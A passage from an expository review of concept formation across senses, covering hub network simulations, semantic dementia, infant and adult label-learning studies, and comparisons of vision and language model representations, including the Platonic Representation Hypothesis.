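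Rogers and colleagues trained the network on 48 invented objects whose patterns of overlap imitated those in the real descriptions and drawings. In the verbal inputs, fruits formed a separate cluster slightly closer to the animals. In the visual inputs, they were scattered among the manufactured objects. In the hidden units, fruits formed their own cluster, but it was much closer to the manufactured objects than to the animals. Joint learning can therefore give a category a position it has in neither modality. But the verbal inputs already separated fruits from everything else, so the network did not have to discover that boundary.

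The 2004 network also had no route that avoided the hub, so it could not test the third premise. Jackson, Rogers and Lambon Ralph tested that premise by comparing seven architectures. They invented 16 items with 12 features in each of three modalities. In each modality, five features varied together and sorted the items into a grouping specific to that modality. Another twelve features, spread across all three modalities, sorted the items into a shared grouping. If those twelve are spread evenly, a learner with one modality has five features that support that modality's grouping and only four that support the shared one. A learner that combines the modalities has twelve features that support the shared grouping and five that support each of the others.

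All seven networks had 60 hidden units and 3,132 adjustable connections, and differed only in how the units were connected. In the first phase, each network received an item's features in one modality and had to produce its features in all three. In the second, an extra signal specified which modality to respond in, and the network had to produce no output in the others. The second phase is closer to everyday behaviour, since people should treat dogs and wolves differently when deciding whether an animal is safe, but alike when describing its appearance.

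The *conceptual abstraction score* is a form of the representational similarity analysis described earlier. For every pair of items, the experimenters correlated the two full lists of 36 features, which gave a target matrix $S_{\text{all}}$. They did the same with the activity in each region $r$ of hidden units, which gave a matrix $S_r$, and took the best match:

$$A=\max_r\ \text{corr}\big(\text{pairs of }S_r,\ \text{pairs of }S_{\text{all}}\big).$$

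The table shows how far each architecture's average score exceeded that of the network without a hub, calculated from the midpoints of the reported confidence intervals. A perfect score is 1.

| Architecture | Gain when producing all features | Gain when producing only the requested modality |
|---|---|---|
| No hub, modalities connected directly | 0 | 0 |
| A separate hub for each pair of modalities | 0.20 | 0.07 |
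| One hub for all three | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| One hub behind an extra layer | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| The same, with a few direct links from each modality to the hub | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| One hub behind a layer of pairwise hubs | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| The same, with a few direct links from each modality to the hub | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The comparison in the sixth row is the most informative. That network had a hub for all three modalities as well as pairwise hubs, and it scored about the same as the network with pairwise hubs alone. Jackson and colleagues explain that a network with a shorter route between two modalities has little need for the longer one. Connecting all the senses to one hub therefore produces abstract concepts only if the network also depends on that hub to translate between them. The direct links in the fifth row do no harm because they run to the hub and not around it, and they probably help by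 letting error signals reach the hub through fewer layers.

The extra layer improved the score only in the second phase, where the network had to respond differently to the same item on different occasions. The layer shields the hub from the current task. When the experimenters connected the task signal straight to the hub instead of to the modality-specific units, the score fell by about 0.32.

Every architecture learned its tasks, and the one without a hub learned fastest, so a model can translate correctly between modalities without abstract concepts. The hub's advantage appeared when the networks learned something new about an item and had to apply it in other contexts. There, the ranking of the architectures matched their abstraction scores. However, those scores depend on defining a correct concept as one that reflects all the features weighted equally, and the experimenters designed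 the features so that the shared grouping would dominate. If the modalities share a confound, a hub would presumably represent it just as faithfully.

### What patients lose in semantic dementia

Much of the evidence for a hub in the human brain comes from semantic dementia, a disease that wastes the front parts of both temporal lobes. Patterson, Nestor and Rogers (2007), in *Where do you know what you know?*, describe a patient, Mr M, who could remind his wife where to turn on a route they had not driven recently, but then pointed at the sheep in a field and asked her what they were. Semantic dementia affects knowledge of all kinds of things, however doctors test it, but according to *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* (2015), perception, reasoning and memory for events stay normal or nearly normal until late in the disease.

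Hoffman, Evans and Lambon Ralph (2014), in *The anterior temporal lobes are critically involved in acquiring new conceptual knowledge*, explain why semantic dementia is hard to reconcile with Wernicke's account. If concepts consist only of links among sensory regions, damage in one place should mainly affect one modality, and a patient should lose everything only after damage nearly everywhere. In semantic dementia, however, damage centred on one region affects every modality.

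Patients also lose knowledge in a similar way to a network with a damaged hub. Rogers and colleagues removed between 10% and 35% of their network's connections and compared its naming errors with those of 15 patients over 57 test sessions. With moderate damage, both tended to name a similar thing, such as "horse" for a zebra. With severe damage, both more often gave no name or a general one, such as "animal". In the network, a zebra differs from a horse only within a small region of the hub's possible states. Damage pushes the activity out of that region, and it then settles into the more general pattern for horses. Hoffman and colleagues also cite patients whose concept boundaries have moved, so that they reject an emu as a bird but accept a butterfly.

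Patients usually sort pictures more accurately into broad categories, such as living and manufactured things, than into narrower ones, such as land animals and birds. The damaged network predicted the reverse for fruit, because its hub places fruits near manufactured objects. The patients showed the same reversal, at least with pictures. Those with the most severe impairment scored at or below chance when sorting fruit into living or manufactured things, but made no errors when the choice was between land animals, air creatures, and fruit and vegetables. The pattern was less clear with printed words, partly because few severely impaired patients took that test. This is better evidence than the match in naming errors, because the network predicted a specific confusion between fruit and manufactured things that the general course of the disease would not lead us to expect.

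Hoffman and colleagues tested whether such patients can form new concepts. Seven patients and twelve healthy people learned to sort abstract patterns into two categories. The number of shapes, the type of shape and the background colour each indicated the right category on 78% of trials, so perfect performance required using all three. Both groups averaged 67% correct over training, but the healthy participants learned something about all three features, while four patients learned about only one. Patient P.W. sorted every pattern by its shapes. On trials where the best-learned feature indicated the wrong category, patients did much worse than the healthy group. The patients could see the patterns well enough, since they scored close to perfect when picking the odd one out.

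P.W. drew a sharp boundary between the categories but put it in the wrong place, like the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. The experiment shows that the damaged region helps combine features, but because the patterns were purely visual, it doesn't show that the region combines information from different senses.

### The case for a distributed system

In *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations*, Anand, Patterson and colleagues (2024) call the two sides of the debate "distributed-only" and "distributed plus hub". Both sides accept that knowledge of how a wolf looks and sounds depends on sensory regions, but they disagree about whether the brain needs anything beyond the links between those regions.

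Critics of the hub view point out that semantic dementia is a poor guide to where the brain stores concepts. As *The perirhinal cortex and conceptual processing* notes, the damage spreads widely through the anterior temporal lobes and beyond, so it is hard to tell which part causes which loss. *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia* found that patients' trouble with naming was associated with shrinkage at the very front of the temporal lobe, but their trouble understanding words was more closely associated with shrinkage further back. On that evidence, the hub might supply names for concepts that the brain stores elsewhere. *Breakdown of category-specific word representations in a brain-constrained neurocomputational model* simulates semantic dementia without assigning concepts to any region in advance. The model strengthens connections between units that are active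 together, which is closer to how the brain learns than the error correction used in hub networks.

Supporters of the hub reply that older studies could rarely have detected it. *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown* explains that classical theories of language loss relied on strokes that seldom damage both anterior temporal lobes, and that many brain scans pick up a poor signal from the area. This explains the missing evidence, but not why word comprehension correlates with regions further back. The simulations show that a single hub is a good way to get abstract concepts, but the brain may have found another.

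### Watching people learn new objects

A more direct test is to scan people before and after they learn that a shape and a sound belong together. Li, Ladyka-Wojcik and colleagues did this in *Experience transforms crossmodal object representations in the anterior temporal lobes*. They made three unfamiliar sounds and 3D-printed three unfamiliar shapes, each with a speaker inside. On the first day, participants handled the silent shapes and heard the sounds separately. On the second, they saw the shapes and heard the sounds in a brain scanner, separately and together. On the third, each shape played its own sound, and every participant learned the pairings perfectly. On the fourth, they repeated the scan. Most analyses used data from 17 people.

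In the scanner, some combinations matched the learned pairings and others did not, but both sets used the same shapes and sounds. If the brain represents an object only by its separate features, it should respond to both sets in the same way. After learning, but not before, the temporal pole, at the front tip of the temporal lobe, responded more strongly to the mismatched combinations. In the perirhinal cortex, on the lobe's inner side, activity for a combination at first resembled activity for the shape alone more than for the sound alone. This visual bias disappeared after learning. Li and colleagues suggest that this is how object concepts become abstract.

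*eLife* published the reviewers' objections alongside the paper. One reviewer pointed out that people learned the arbitrary shapes and sounds over a short period, whereas they learn how frogs look and croak over years. The stronger response to mismatched combinations might only reflect their novelty, and the perirhinal change might be noise from comparing scans made on different days. The reviewer also named other candidate regions, especially in the parietal lobe, and quoted an earlier review that called the front of the temporal lobe "unlikely to be a critical hub". In response, the experimenters softened their claims, changed the title and examined the hippocampus and the inferior parietal lobe, neither of which distinguished learned from unlearned combinations. The experimenters also argued that noise was unlikely to explain the perirhinal change, because other regions with equally weak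 signals did not change.

Two of the findings fit the hub theory poorly. After learning, participants judged a shape and its paired sound to be more alike, but in the temporal pole the two produced less similar activity than shapes and sounds that did not belong together. If the temporal pole held a representation that stays the same across modalities, the two activity patterns should have become more similar. An exploratory analysis also found no sign that the perirhinal change depended on whether the person had learned the combination, so the change may come from greater familiarity with the shapes and sounds. The study is reasonable evidence that learning a pairing changes the anterior temporal lobes, though its support for the idea that an abstract concept forms there is weak.

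Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga describe more precise recordings, from electrodes that doctors had placed in the temporal poles of epilepsy patients. The patients watched short videos of a person handling an object and judged either the person's gender or the action. The responses depended on the task, and signals passed in both directions between the tip of the temporal pole and the area just behind it, much as in the layered network with direct links. The recordings are evidence of how the region is wired, but they don't test whether it joins the senses, because the task was visual.

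### A hub for artificial networks

Large language models may develop something like a hub on their own, but VanRullen and Kanai's *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* (2021) proposed designing one. Global workspace theory holds that specialised processes in the brain share information by broadcasting it through a common workspace. The paper's *global latent workspace* is a representation space between networks already trained on separate modalities. Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen tested a version for images and language in *Semi-Supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace* (2024).

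Let $u$ be the representation that a trained image network gives a photograph, and $v$ the representation that a language network gives its description. Two new encoders, $e_u$ and $e_v$, map these into the workspace, and two decoders, $d_u$ and $d_v$, map back out. The original networks stay frozen. The training combines several objectives, including

$$L_{\text{translation}}=\lVert d_v(e_u(u))-v\rVert^2,\qquad L_{\text{cycle}}=\lVert d_u(e_v(d_v(e_u(u))))-u\rVert^2 .$$

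The first objective encodes a photograph of a wolf into the workspace, decodes it as a description and compares the result with the true description, so it needs a matched pair. The second, called *cycle consistency*, translates the photograph into a description and back into an image representation, then compares the result with the original, so it needs only the photograph. A similar objective starts from a description and needs only that. Shorter cycles encode an input into the workspace and decode it directly back into the same modality, and a contrastive objective brings matched pairs closer together inside the workspace.

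Cycle consistency cannot replace matched pairs altogether. A system that describes every wolf as a dog and every dog as a wolf can still recover each original photograph from its description, so its cycle error can be zero. Five groups of animal pictures can be matched with five names in 120 ways, and all of them can give zero cycle error if the groups have no other structure. A few matched pairs are enough to rule out the wrong matchings. Devillers and colleagues found that their system needed four to seven times fewer matched pairs than one that learned only from matched pairs.

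Maytié and colleagues also tested the workspace for abstraction in *Zero-Shot Cross-Modal Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies through a Global Workspace* (2024). They trained a controller on lists of an object's attributes, such as its position, and then gave it images instead. The controller worked without further training, as did one trained on images and then given attributes. A comparable system with only contrastive training did not transfer as well, which suggests that bringing matched pairs together is not always enough to make their representations interchangeable.

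A workspace of this kind can rearrange the distinctions it receives but cannot add to them, because the original networks stay frozen. If the image network gives huskies and wolves the same representation, the workspace has to translate both into the same description, no matter how many recordings and captions it learns from.

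## The view that language draws the boundaries

De Sa and Ballard's algorithm did not find the number of categories, and a workspace built on frozen encoders cannot add new ones, but words can do both. A child who hears some animals called "dog" and others "wolf" learns that there are two categories and gets examples of each. According to one view, most of the benefit of combining modalities comes from learning categories this way. Animals' looks and sounds vary by degrees, and a breeder could produce an animal at almost any point between a husky and a wolf, but a speaker still has to choose a word for it.

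An early version of this view comes from William James, who suggested that people learn to tell wines apart partly by their names, which differ more clearly than the tastes (*Labels Direct Infants' Attention to Commonalities during Novel Category Learning*). Lupyan (2026) extends the idea to machines in *How important is language for human-like intelligence*, arguing that a language contains abstractions that many generations have worked out, so any sufficiently powerful system that learns from language, biological or artificial, also learns a compressed model of the world.

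Languages divide some continuous ranges, such as color, differently. Speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, are less likely than English speakers to remember the difference between shades that English calls blue and green, according to Northwestern University (2016). Because adults have used their language for decades, many researchers instead study infants or teach people new categories.

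### Names and infants' categories

*Consistent (but not variable) names as invitations to form object categories* (Waxman and Braun, 2005) describes how Waxman and Markow (1995) tested infants aged 12 to 13 months. An experimenter gave each infant four toys from one category, such as animals, one at a time. Some infants heard a new word with the toys ("See the blicket?"), while others heard only "See here?". The experimenter then offered another animal and something else, such as a fruit. An infant who has noticed that the earlier toys were all animals should find the fruit more interesting. Infants who had heard the new word preferred the fruit, but the others showed no reliable preference. In a later experiment, tones of the same length and loudness as the naming phrase did not have this effect.

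Waxman and Braun then tested whether the toys had to share a name. They divided 54 infants into three groups. One group heard the same new noun for every toy in a set, another heard a different noun for each toy, and the third heard no noun. Each infant's score was the share of attention given to the toy from the new category, so 0.5 means no preference. Infants who heard one repeated noun averaged 0.64, compared with 0.56 for those who heard different nouns and 0.57 for those who heard none. In the repeated-noun group, 16 of 18 infants scored above 0.5, compared with 12 and 10 in the other two groups.

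Naming the toys therefore helped only when they shared a name. The evidence is not strong, though, because the repeated-noun group's lead over the other two groups combined is significant only on a one-sided test. Small samples are common in this field. Lewis and Long's *Label advantage in concept learning* lists 102 experiments with 1,664 participants in total, about 16 per experiment.

Infants can also form categories without names. In Waxman and Markow's study, they didn't need names for narrow categories such as horses. *From perceptual to language-mediated categorization* points out that infants in other studies formed categories while looking at objects in silence, which makes it unclear what labels add. *Categorization in infancy* offers one answer. Infants in that study learned a new category with or without labels, but with labels they attended more to what the objects had in common,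 and without labels they attended more to how the objects varied.

Animals and fruits are easy to tell apart, so these experiments don't show that a name can create a boundary. The Northwestern researchers tested whether it can, using cartoon creatures that changed gradually from one form to another. Nine-month-olds saw each creature appear in the middle of a screen, move to one side and disappear. Some heard the same name for every creature, and others heard a different name for each end of the range. Infants who heard two names learned which side to watch when a new creature appeared, even one from near the middle of the range. Infants who heard one name did not, although the creatures moved in the same way. This is the most direct evidence for the view, because infants divided the range only when they heard two names.

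### Do redundant labels help adults?

*Language Is Not Just for Talking* (Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland, 2007) tested whether a label helps even when it adds no information. Participants learned to approach one kind of alien and avoid another. One kind had a flatter base and a subtle ridge on its head, and the other had a rounder base and a smoother head. After each choice, a bell or buzzer signalled whether it was correct. Some participants then saw a nonsense word, "leebish" or "grecious", that named the alien's kind, which they could already work out from the bell or buzzer.

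The second experiment had 75 participants and nine rounds of 16 trials. One group saw the written word, and another heard it spoken. A third saw the alien move up or down to where it "lived", which distinguished the two kinds just as well as a name. A fourth got no extra cue. Both groups given words learned faster than the other two. The difference in learning between groups accounted for about 7% of the variation left after removing the other effects (partial eta-squared = 0.07).

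Kaicher (2025), in *Replication of 'Language is not Just for Talking'*, repeated this experiment online with 76 adults and found no sign that labels sped up learning. Over all nine rounds, people who heard the words scored 4.6 percentage points higher than those without a cue, but people who read the words scored 3.9 points lower. Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams (2026), in *Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning*, also report a failed replication, probably with the same data.

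Kaicher's result is weaker evidence against the effect than it looks. The analysis treats each participant's nine scores as if they came from nine different people. This makes steady differences between groups look more reliable than they are. It also counts differences in ability between participants as noise, which makes differences in learning speed harder to detect. The test statistic for learning speed was 0.235, when chance alone would typically give about 1, so the estimate of noise was probably much too high.

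Other replications have been more successful. In two experiments reported in *The facilitating effect of redundant linguistic labels on concept formation*, Werner taught people to distinguish two kinds of fish. Those who saw labels learned faster and still did better a day later. In *The special role of verbal labels in concept formation*, by Werner, Braun and colleagues, the label group did better than the unlabelled group during training, but showed only a tendency towards an advantage in a later test without labels or feedback. Labels probably help, though the benefit seems to depend on details of the task.

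*Mind Melds* uses Lupyan's label-feedback hypothesis to explain how labels might sharpen categories. Each time someone hears "leebish", the word becomes more strongly linked to features that all leebish aliens share, such as the flat base, than to features that vary. Seeing one of these aliens later brings the word to mind, and the word strengthens the person's response to the shared features. In the study's experiments, redundant nonsense labels also made different people's representations more alike.

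This mechanism doesn't have to move the boundary. In the alien and fish experiments, feedback already specified the correct boundary, so labels could only affect how quickly or sharply people learned it. People can use categories with little language. *Influence of language on perception and concept formation* cites a study in which people with aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by brain damage, performed normally on a categorisation task. But most of them would have learned their categories before they lost language, so the study doesn't show that people can learn categories without words.

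### Vision models trained with and without words

Vision models are often trained without language, which would be hard to do with a child. In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) compared image encoders trained without labels to ones trained with class labels such as "wolf" and ones trained with whole sentences. They also tested models trained only on text. If language draws the boundaries between concepts, encoders trained with more language should represent objects in a way that better matches how English speakers describe them.

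The comparison used 1,854 kinds of object and 278 attributes that people associate with objects, such as "has 4 legs" and "is dangerous". OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled which attributes applied to which objects. For each attribute, Oneata and colleagues trained a linear probe on some kinds of object and tested it on others. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and subtracted the score expected from guessing. They also trained probes to predict how people had rated 155 concepts for qualities such as brightness and pain, on a seven-level scale.

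| Model | Training | Attribute score (higher is better) | Rating error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, untrained | none | 15.4 | 1.43 |
| ViT-MAE | 1.3 million images | 35.6 | 0.94 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million images | 44.5 | 0.80 |
| Max ViT | 1.3 million images with class labels | 29.0 | 1.37 |
| Max ViT | 14 million images with class labels | 43.3 | 0.84 |
| Swin-V2 | 14 million images, possibly with class labels | 47.0 | 0.74 |
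| CLIP image encoder | 400 million images with captions | 48.4 | 0.74 |
| SigLIP | 4 billion images with captions | 50.1 | 0.71 |
| FastText | text | 40.2 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2B | text | 49.8 | 0.67 |

SigLIP, the best image encoder trained with captions, scored only slightly higher than the best text-only model on attributes, and lower on ratings. DINOv2 was trained without labels or captions, but its attribute score was 84% of the way from the untrained encoder's score to SigLIP's. DINOv2 also beat FastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector. A model can therefore learn from pictures alone much of what English speakers say about objects.

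Oneata and colleagues describe Swin-V2 as trained without labels and suggest that class labels are harmful, citing Max ViT's lower score. But the developers of the Swin-V2 version they list probably trained it to classify labelled ImageNet pictures. If so, a model trained with class labels beat DINOv2, and the case against labels is much weaker. There is still some evidence against labels among the models trained on 1.3 million images, where Max ViT scored 6.6 points below ViT-MAE, which was trained without labels, though the two also differ in architecture.

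The image encoders also had an advantage on attributes that people cannot see. Models in general predicted attributes about kind, motion and taste most easily. The encoders trained with captions generally did better than the fixed word vectors, and to some extent better than the language models, even on attributes about an object's function and on encyclopaedic facts. But the text-only model was clearly better on one of the four attributes for which Oneata and colleagues give separate scores.

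| Attribute | Type | Swin-V2 | CLIP image encoder | Gemma 2B | CLIP text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| has 4 legs | visual form | 78.5 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 71.6 |
| made of wood | visual surface | 46.1 | 47.8 | 49.7 | 43.8 |
| tastes sweet | taste | 72.9 | 72.9 | 71.8 | 59.8 |
| is dangerous | encyclopaedic | 38.7 | 44.8 | 51.0 | 38.9 |

An image encoder can predict sweetness without any information about taste, because almost everything sweet is food and food is easy to recognise. Oneata and colleagues checked this explanation and found that every model did better on attributes whose examples mostly belong to one broad category. Dangerous things are less visually alike. Tigers and guns look nothing like each other, and a kitchen knife may be more dangerous than a sword in a museum. Language may matter most for categories like this, whose members share a role in human life more than an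 appearance, though one attribute is not enough to establish that.

The study also gives limited evidence about boundaries, because Oneata and colleagues averaged each image encoder's vectors over all the photographs of one kind of object before they trained the probes. To test wolves and dogs this way, they would first have to sort the photographs by animal, so a high score wouldn't show that the model would separate the two itself.

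### Captions or better pictures?

The CLIP and DINOv2 encoders are the same size, but CLIP was trained on nearly three times as many images, from a different collection. The 3.9-point gap between their attribute scores could therefore come from the images instead of the captions. Oneata and colleagues also tested a CLIP-style encoder trained on another web collection for the same number of examples. Its attribute score of 47.7 was close to the original's 48.4. But its rating error was 0.79, compared with DINOv2's 0.80, so changing the collection removed most of CLIP's advantage on the ratings.

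Researchers had met this confound earlier. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, lost much less accuracy than older classifiers on unfamiliar kinds of picture, such as sketches. Many people credited its training captions. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested that explanation against several others, including the number and variety of training images. They recovered the original captions of over 460,000 photographs in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled images. A model trained on these captions was no more robust than models trained on ordinary class labels. They concluded that CLIP was robust mainly because its training images were more varied. The husky experiment would lead us to expect this, since photographs of wolves on grass would correct the snow shortcut with or without a caption.

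Captions can still help a model learn features for new tasks. Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, compared CLIP-style training with image-only training under closely matched conditions. Captions helped when the dataset was large and the captions described the images consistently. Otherwise they could make the features worse. Similarly, a name helped the infants in Waxman and Braun's study only when the experimenter used it for every toy in the set.

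Even that advantage may shrink with scale. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained image-only models and CLIP models on the same web images. The image-only models improved faster as they grew, and matched CLIP on a broad set of tests that involve answering questions about pictures. However, web images often contain printed words, and training on more images with text made the models better at reading charts and documents. Printed words probably don't explain how such models learn about objects, since Karki and colleagues' DINO encoder made little connection between printed words and photographs.

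Language can also influence an image-only model through the choice of pictures. ImageNet's creators organised it by English nouns, and DINOv2's developers selected many of its training images for their similarity to existing collections, including ImageNet. A collection built from a list of nouns probably contains many clear pictures of wolves and dogs but few of animals in between. The gaps in the data would then follow the boundaries between words, and a model could learn those boundaries without seeing any labels. These comparisons don't rule this out, because people chose or filtered the images in all of them.

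### Do other modalities converge on language?

Huh and colleagues proposed that separately trained models converge on a shared representation of the world. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* that models converge specifically on the structure of language. The name refers to Wittgenstein's remark that the limits of his language are the limits of his world. Zhang and colleagues interpret their results using the information bottleneck, a theory of how a system can discard detail while keeping what it needs for a task. On their account, enough compression pushes any representation towards discrete parts that combine, as words do.

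They tested 29 language models, 22 vision models and 7 models of three-dimensional shapes. Common measures such as CKA and mutual nearest neighbours give the same score in both directions, so they cannot indicate whether vision is moving towards language or language towards vision. Zhang and colleagues used *cycle-kNN*, which can differ by direction. For $N$ items with representations $X$ in one model and $Y$ in another,

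$$\text{cycle}_k(X\to Y)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\Big[\,i\in\bigcup_{j\in N_Y(i)}N_X(j)\Big],$$

where $N_X$ and $N_Y$ again give an item's $k$ nearest neighbours. Let $X$ be a vision model and $Y$ a language model. Starting from a captioned photograph of a wolf, the method finds the ten captions nearest to the wolf's caption, takes the photographs that go with them, and finds the ten photographs nearest to each of those. The wolf counts as a success if its own photograph is among them.

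On 1,024 images with text from Wikipedia, the average score was 0.577 from vision to language and 0.566 from language to vision, a gap of about 0.010. The score from vision to language was higher for 530 of the 638 pairs of models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that language has more coherent neighbourhoods and that vision moves towards them.

The formula does not support that conclusion. Suppose the method goes from the wolf to a fox because their captions are close, and returns from the fox to the wolf because their photographs are close. In the opposite direction, it can start from the fox, reach the wolf through the photographs and return through the captions. Every successful round trip can be reversed in this way, so the total number is the same in both directions. The scores can differ only because an item counts once however many of its trips succeed. In a six-item example that Zhang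 and colleagues work through with $k=2$, there are six successful trips each way, but they start from five different items in one direction and three in the other, so the scores are 5/6 and 3/6. A gap reflects how evenly the successes are spread over the items, which can change if, for instance, a few captions are close to many others.

Zhang and colleagues' simulations also show that such a gap can appear without language. They generated pairs of artificial datasets with 1,000 matching points each and packed one more tightly than the other. The gap grew steadily with the difference in density for all eight shapes of data they tried. They present this as the mechanism behind their result, because language models pack their representations tightly at the layers that best match vision. But it means the gap could come entirely from density. The largest gap they report, +0.046, is between three-dimensional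 shapes and images and involves no language model.

Tight packing is also not the same as sharp categories. Zhang and colleagues measure density by the average distance between all pairs of items. Moving every wolf and every dog closer together lowers that average without separating wolves from dogs.

They also found that language models' representations are more similar to one another than vision models' are, with an average CKA of 0.904 against 0.857. They take this as a sign that language models are closer to the common endpoint. A simpler explanation is that all 29 language models learned by predicting the next piece of text, while the vision models had several different training objectives.

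In Zhang and colleagues' results, the largest vision model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.538 from vision to language, while the smallest, with 5.7 million, scored 0.639. If models converged on language as they became more capable, larger vision models should match language better. The two models' gaps were almost the same, at +0.016 and +0.014, and there was no overall trend with size. Training on captions did not widen the gap either. The gap averaged +0.004 for the three CLIP encoders, which were trained on captions and not fine-tuned further, and +0.014 for the four DINOv2 encoders, which were not trained on captions.

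## The view that models of different modalities reach the same concepts separately

A vision model trained on photographs and a language model trained on text may have no training data in common, but both learn from records of the same world. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, this is enough for them to converge on the same representation as they get larger and learn from more data. Huh and colleagues named the hypothesis after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In their analogy, photographs and captions are the shadows, and training recovers a statistical description of the world that casts them.

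If the hypothesis holds, joint training should affect how soon a model reaches good concepts but not which concepts it reaches. Huh and colleagues still recommend training on several modalities, since images could help a language model and text a vision model. But they suggest the main benefit may be that a model needs fewer examples.

### Why separate models might converge

Huh and colleagues argue that the more tasks a model has to do, the fewer representations will work for all of them. A model that only has to sort 20 photographs of wolves and huskies can rely on snow in the background, but one that also has to recognise the animals in summer needs to represent the animals themselves. Larger models can also fit a wider range of functions, so they are more likely to find the best representation if there is one. Finally, training tends to produce simple solutions, which should keep large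 models from settling on needlessly complicated ones.

They also prove convergence for an idealised world of separate events, in which every event has exactly one photograph and one caption, and no two events share either. A contrastive learner in this world learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. With enough data and capacity, it gives two observations the similarity

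$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+c,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is the *pointwise mutual information*, which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If wolves and deer each appear in 1% of moments, chance would bring them together in 0.01%. If they actually appear together in 0.2%, the ratio is 20 and its logarithm is about 3. Each photograph in this world matches one caption, so captions occur together exactly as often as the photographs do, and a learner trained on captions arrives at the same similarities.

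Real photographs and captions don't match one to one. Many photographs fit the caption "a wolf", and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from Huh and colleagues' paper. Because of such differences, they expect image models and text models to agree only to the extent that images and text share information.

Some critics accept that models become more alike but reject the appeal to Plato. *Reality and Practice* argues that the philosophical claim does not follow from the proof, which ends in a statistic about which data occur together. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), some of the measured agreement may reflect spurious correlations. For example, a vision model and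 a language model that both associated wolves with snow would agree with each other and share the husky classifier's mistake.

### The trend with model strength

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with one another. The representations of models that did well on more visual tasks were more alike than those of weak models.

They then compared vision models with language models on images and captions from Wikipedia, using mutual nearest neighbours with $k=10$. The match between a language model's neighbours and those of the vision models rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text. Stronger vision models also matched language models better. CLIP encoders, which learn from captions, matched best, but they matched less well after further training on ImageNet labels.

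Language models that matched the vision model DINOv2 more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. This fits the hypothesis, but larger size and better training could improve both the match and the test scores without one causing the other.

The highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. In a more concrete example of agreement, they arranged colours first by how often they occur near each other in photographs, then by how language models represent them. Both arrangements roughly matched the one people perceive.

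### Linear maps between separately trained models

If two models have learned much the same structure, translating between them should be easy. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) describes an experiment in which Merullo and colleagues connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear map, where each output number is a weighted sum of the numbers in the vision model's vector. Merullo and colleagues trained only the map, and the combined system could caption images and answer questions about them. Koh and colleagues did the same in the opposite direction, and Huh and colleagues cite a study by Ngo and Kim that found a rough linear match between audio and language models. Koepke and colleagues mention work by Jiaang Li and colleagues (2024) on alignment at the level of shared categories.

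Huh and colleagues relate such maps to William Molyneux's 1688 question of whether a person born blind who gained sight could tell shapes apart just by looking. Their hypothesis implies that the person could not do so at first but would soon learn to match what they saw to the shapes they knew by touch. They cite evidence that children born blind learn this quickly after gaining sight.

He and colleagues tested what the shared information consists of. Using 1,000 photographs with human-written captions, they trained linear maps to predict a language model's representations from a vision model's, and the reverse. They scored each map by the correlation between predicted and actual values on held-out items. In both kinds of model, the earliest layers predicted the other modality poorly, and the middle to late layers did best.

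They then altered the photographs. Turning them grey or rotating them by 15 degrees lowered the scores only slightly, but removing the background lowered them more, and removing the foreground objects lowered them further still. Changes to the captions mattered only when the map predicted language from vision. In that direction, keeping only the nouns caused a moderate drop, and scrambling the word order caused the largest one. They conclude that the models share meaning more than surface form. The scrambled captions are weaker evidence for this than the photographs, because scrambled sentences are rare in training data and language models may represent them poorly for that reason alone.

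He and colleagues also used 1,000 text prompts, each with two generated images, one of which people had preferred. The preferred images matched the prompts better in every pair of models tested. The researchers take this as evidence of fine-grained agreement between models. However, people may have preferred an image because it left out less of what the prompt asked for, and a model could detect that without arranging similar images the way another model does.

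Averaging the representations of several captions for one photograph improved the scores up to about ten captions, and averaging those of several generated images for one caption helped up to about seven images. Averaging gave no benefit when He and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that images and captions no longer matched. An average keeps what the examples have in common and loses much of what distinguishes them, so these results are good evidence for shared broad content but provide little evidence about finer distinctions.

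A linear map can also change which items are close together, because it can stretch some directions and shrink others. If a vision model represents tameness only faintly, the map can multiply that signal by ten and move huskies from beside the wolves to beside the beagles. The map's success shows that the vision model contains the information needed to separate huskies from wolves, but not that the model itself groups them separately.

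### Natural abstractions and human concepts

The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, proposed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, makes a related claim that covers people as well as machines. An abstraction here is a summary of a thing that keeps the information relevant to other things far away from it. To predict a planet's orbit, an astronomer can treat a star as a single point with a mass, because the star's other details hardly affect the planet. In symbols, $f(X)$ is a good abstraction of $X$ if

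$$P(Y\mid X)\approx P(Y\mid f(X))$$

for anything $Y$ far enough from $X$. The same summary works for many different $Y$, which makes it worth learning. According to the hypothesis, the world contains many such summaries, and most capable learners will come to use roughly the same ones. "Wolf" is a plausible example, because knowing that an animal is a wolf helps to predict its howl, its diet and how it will behave towards sheep.

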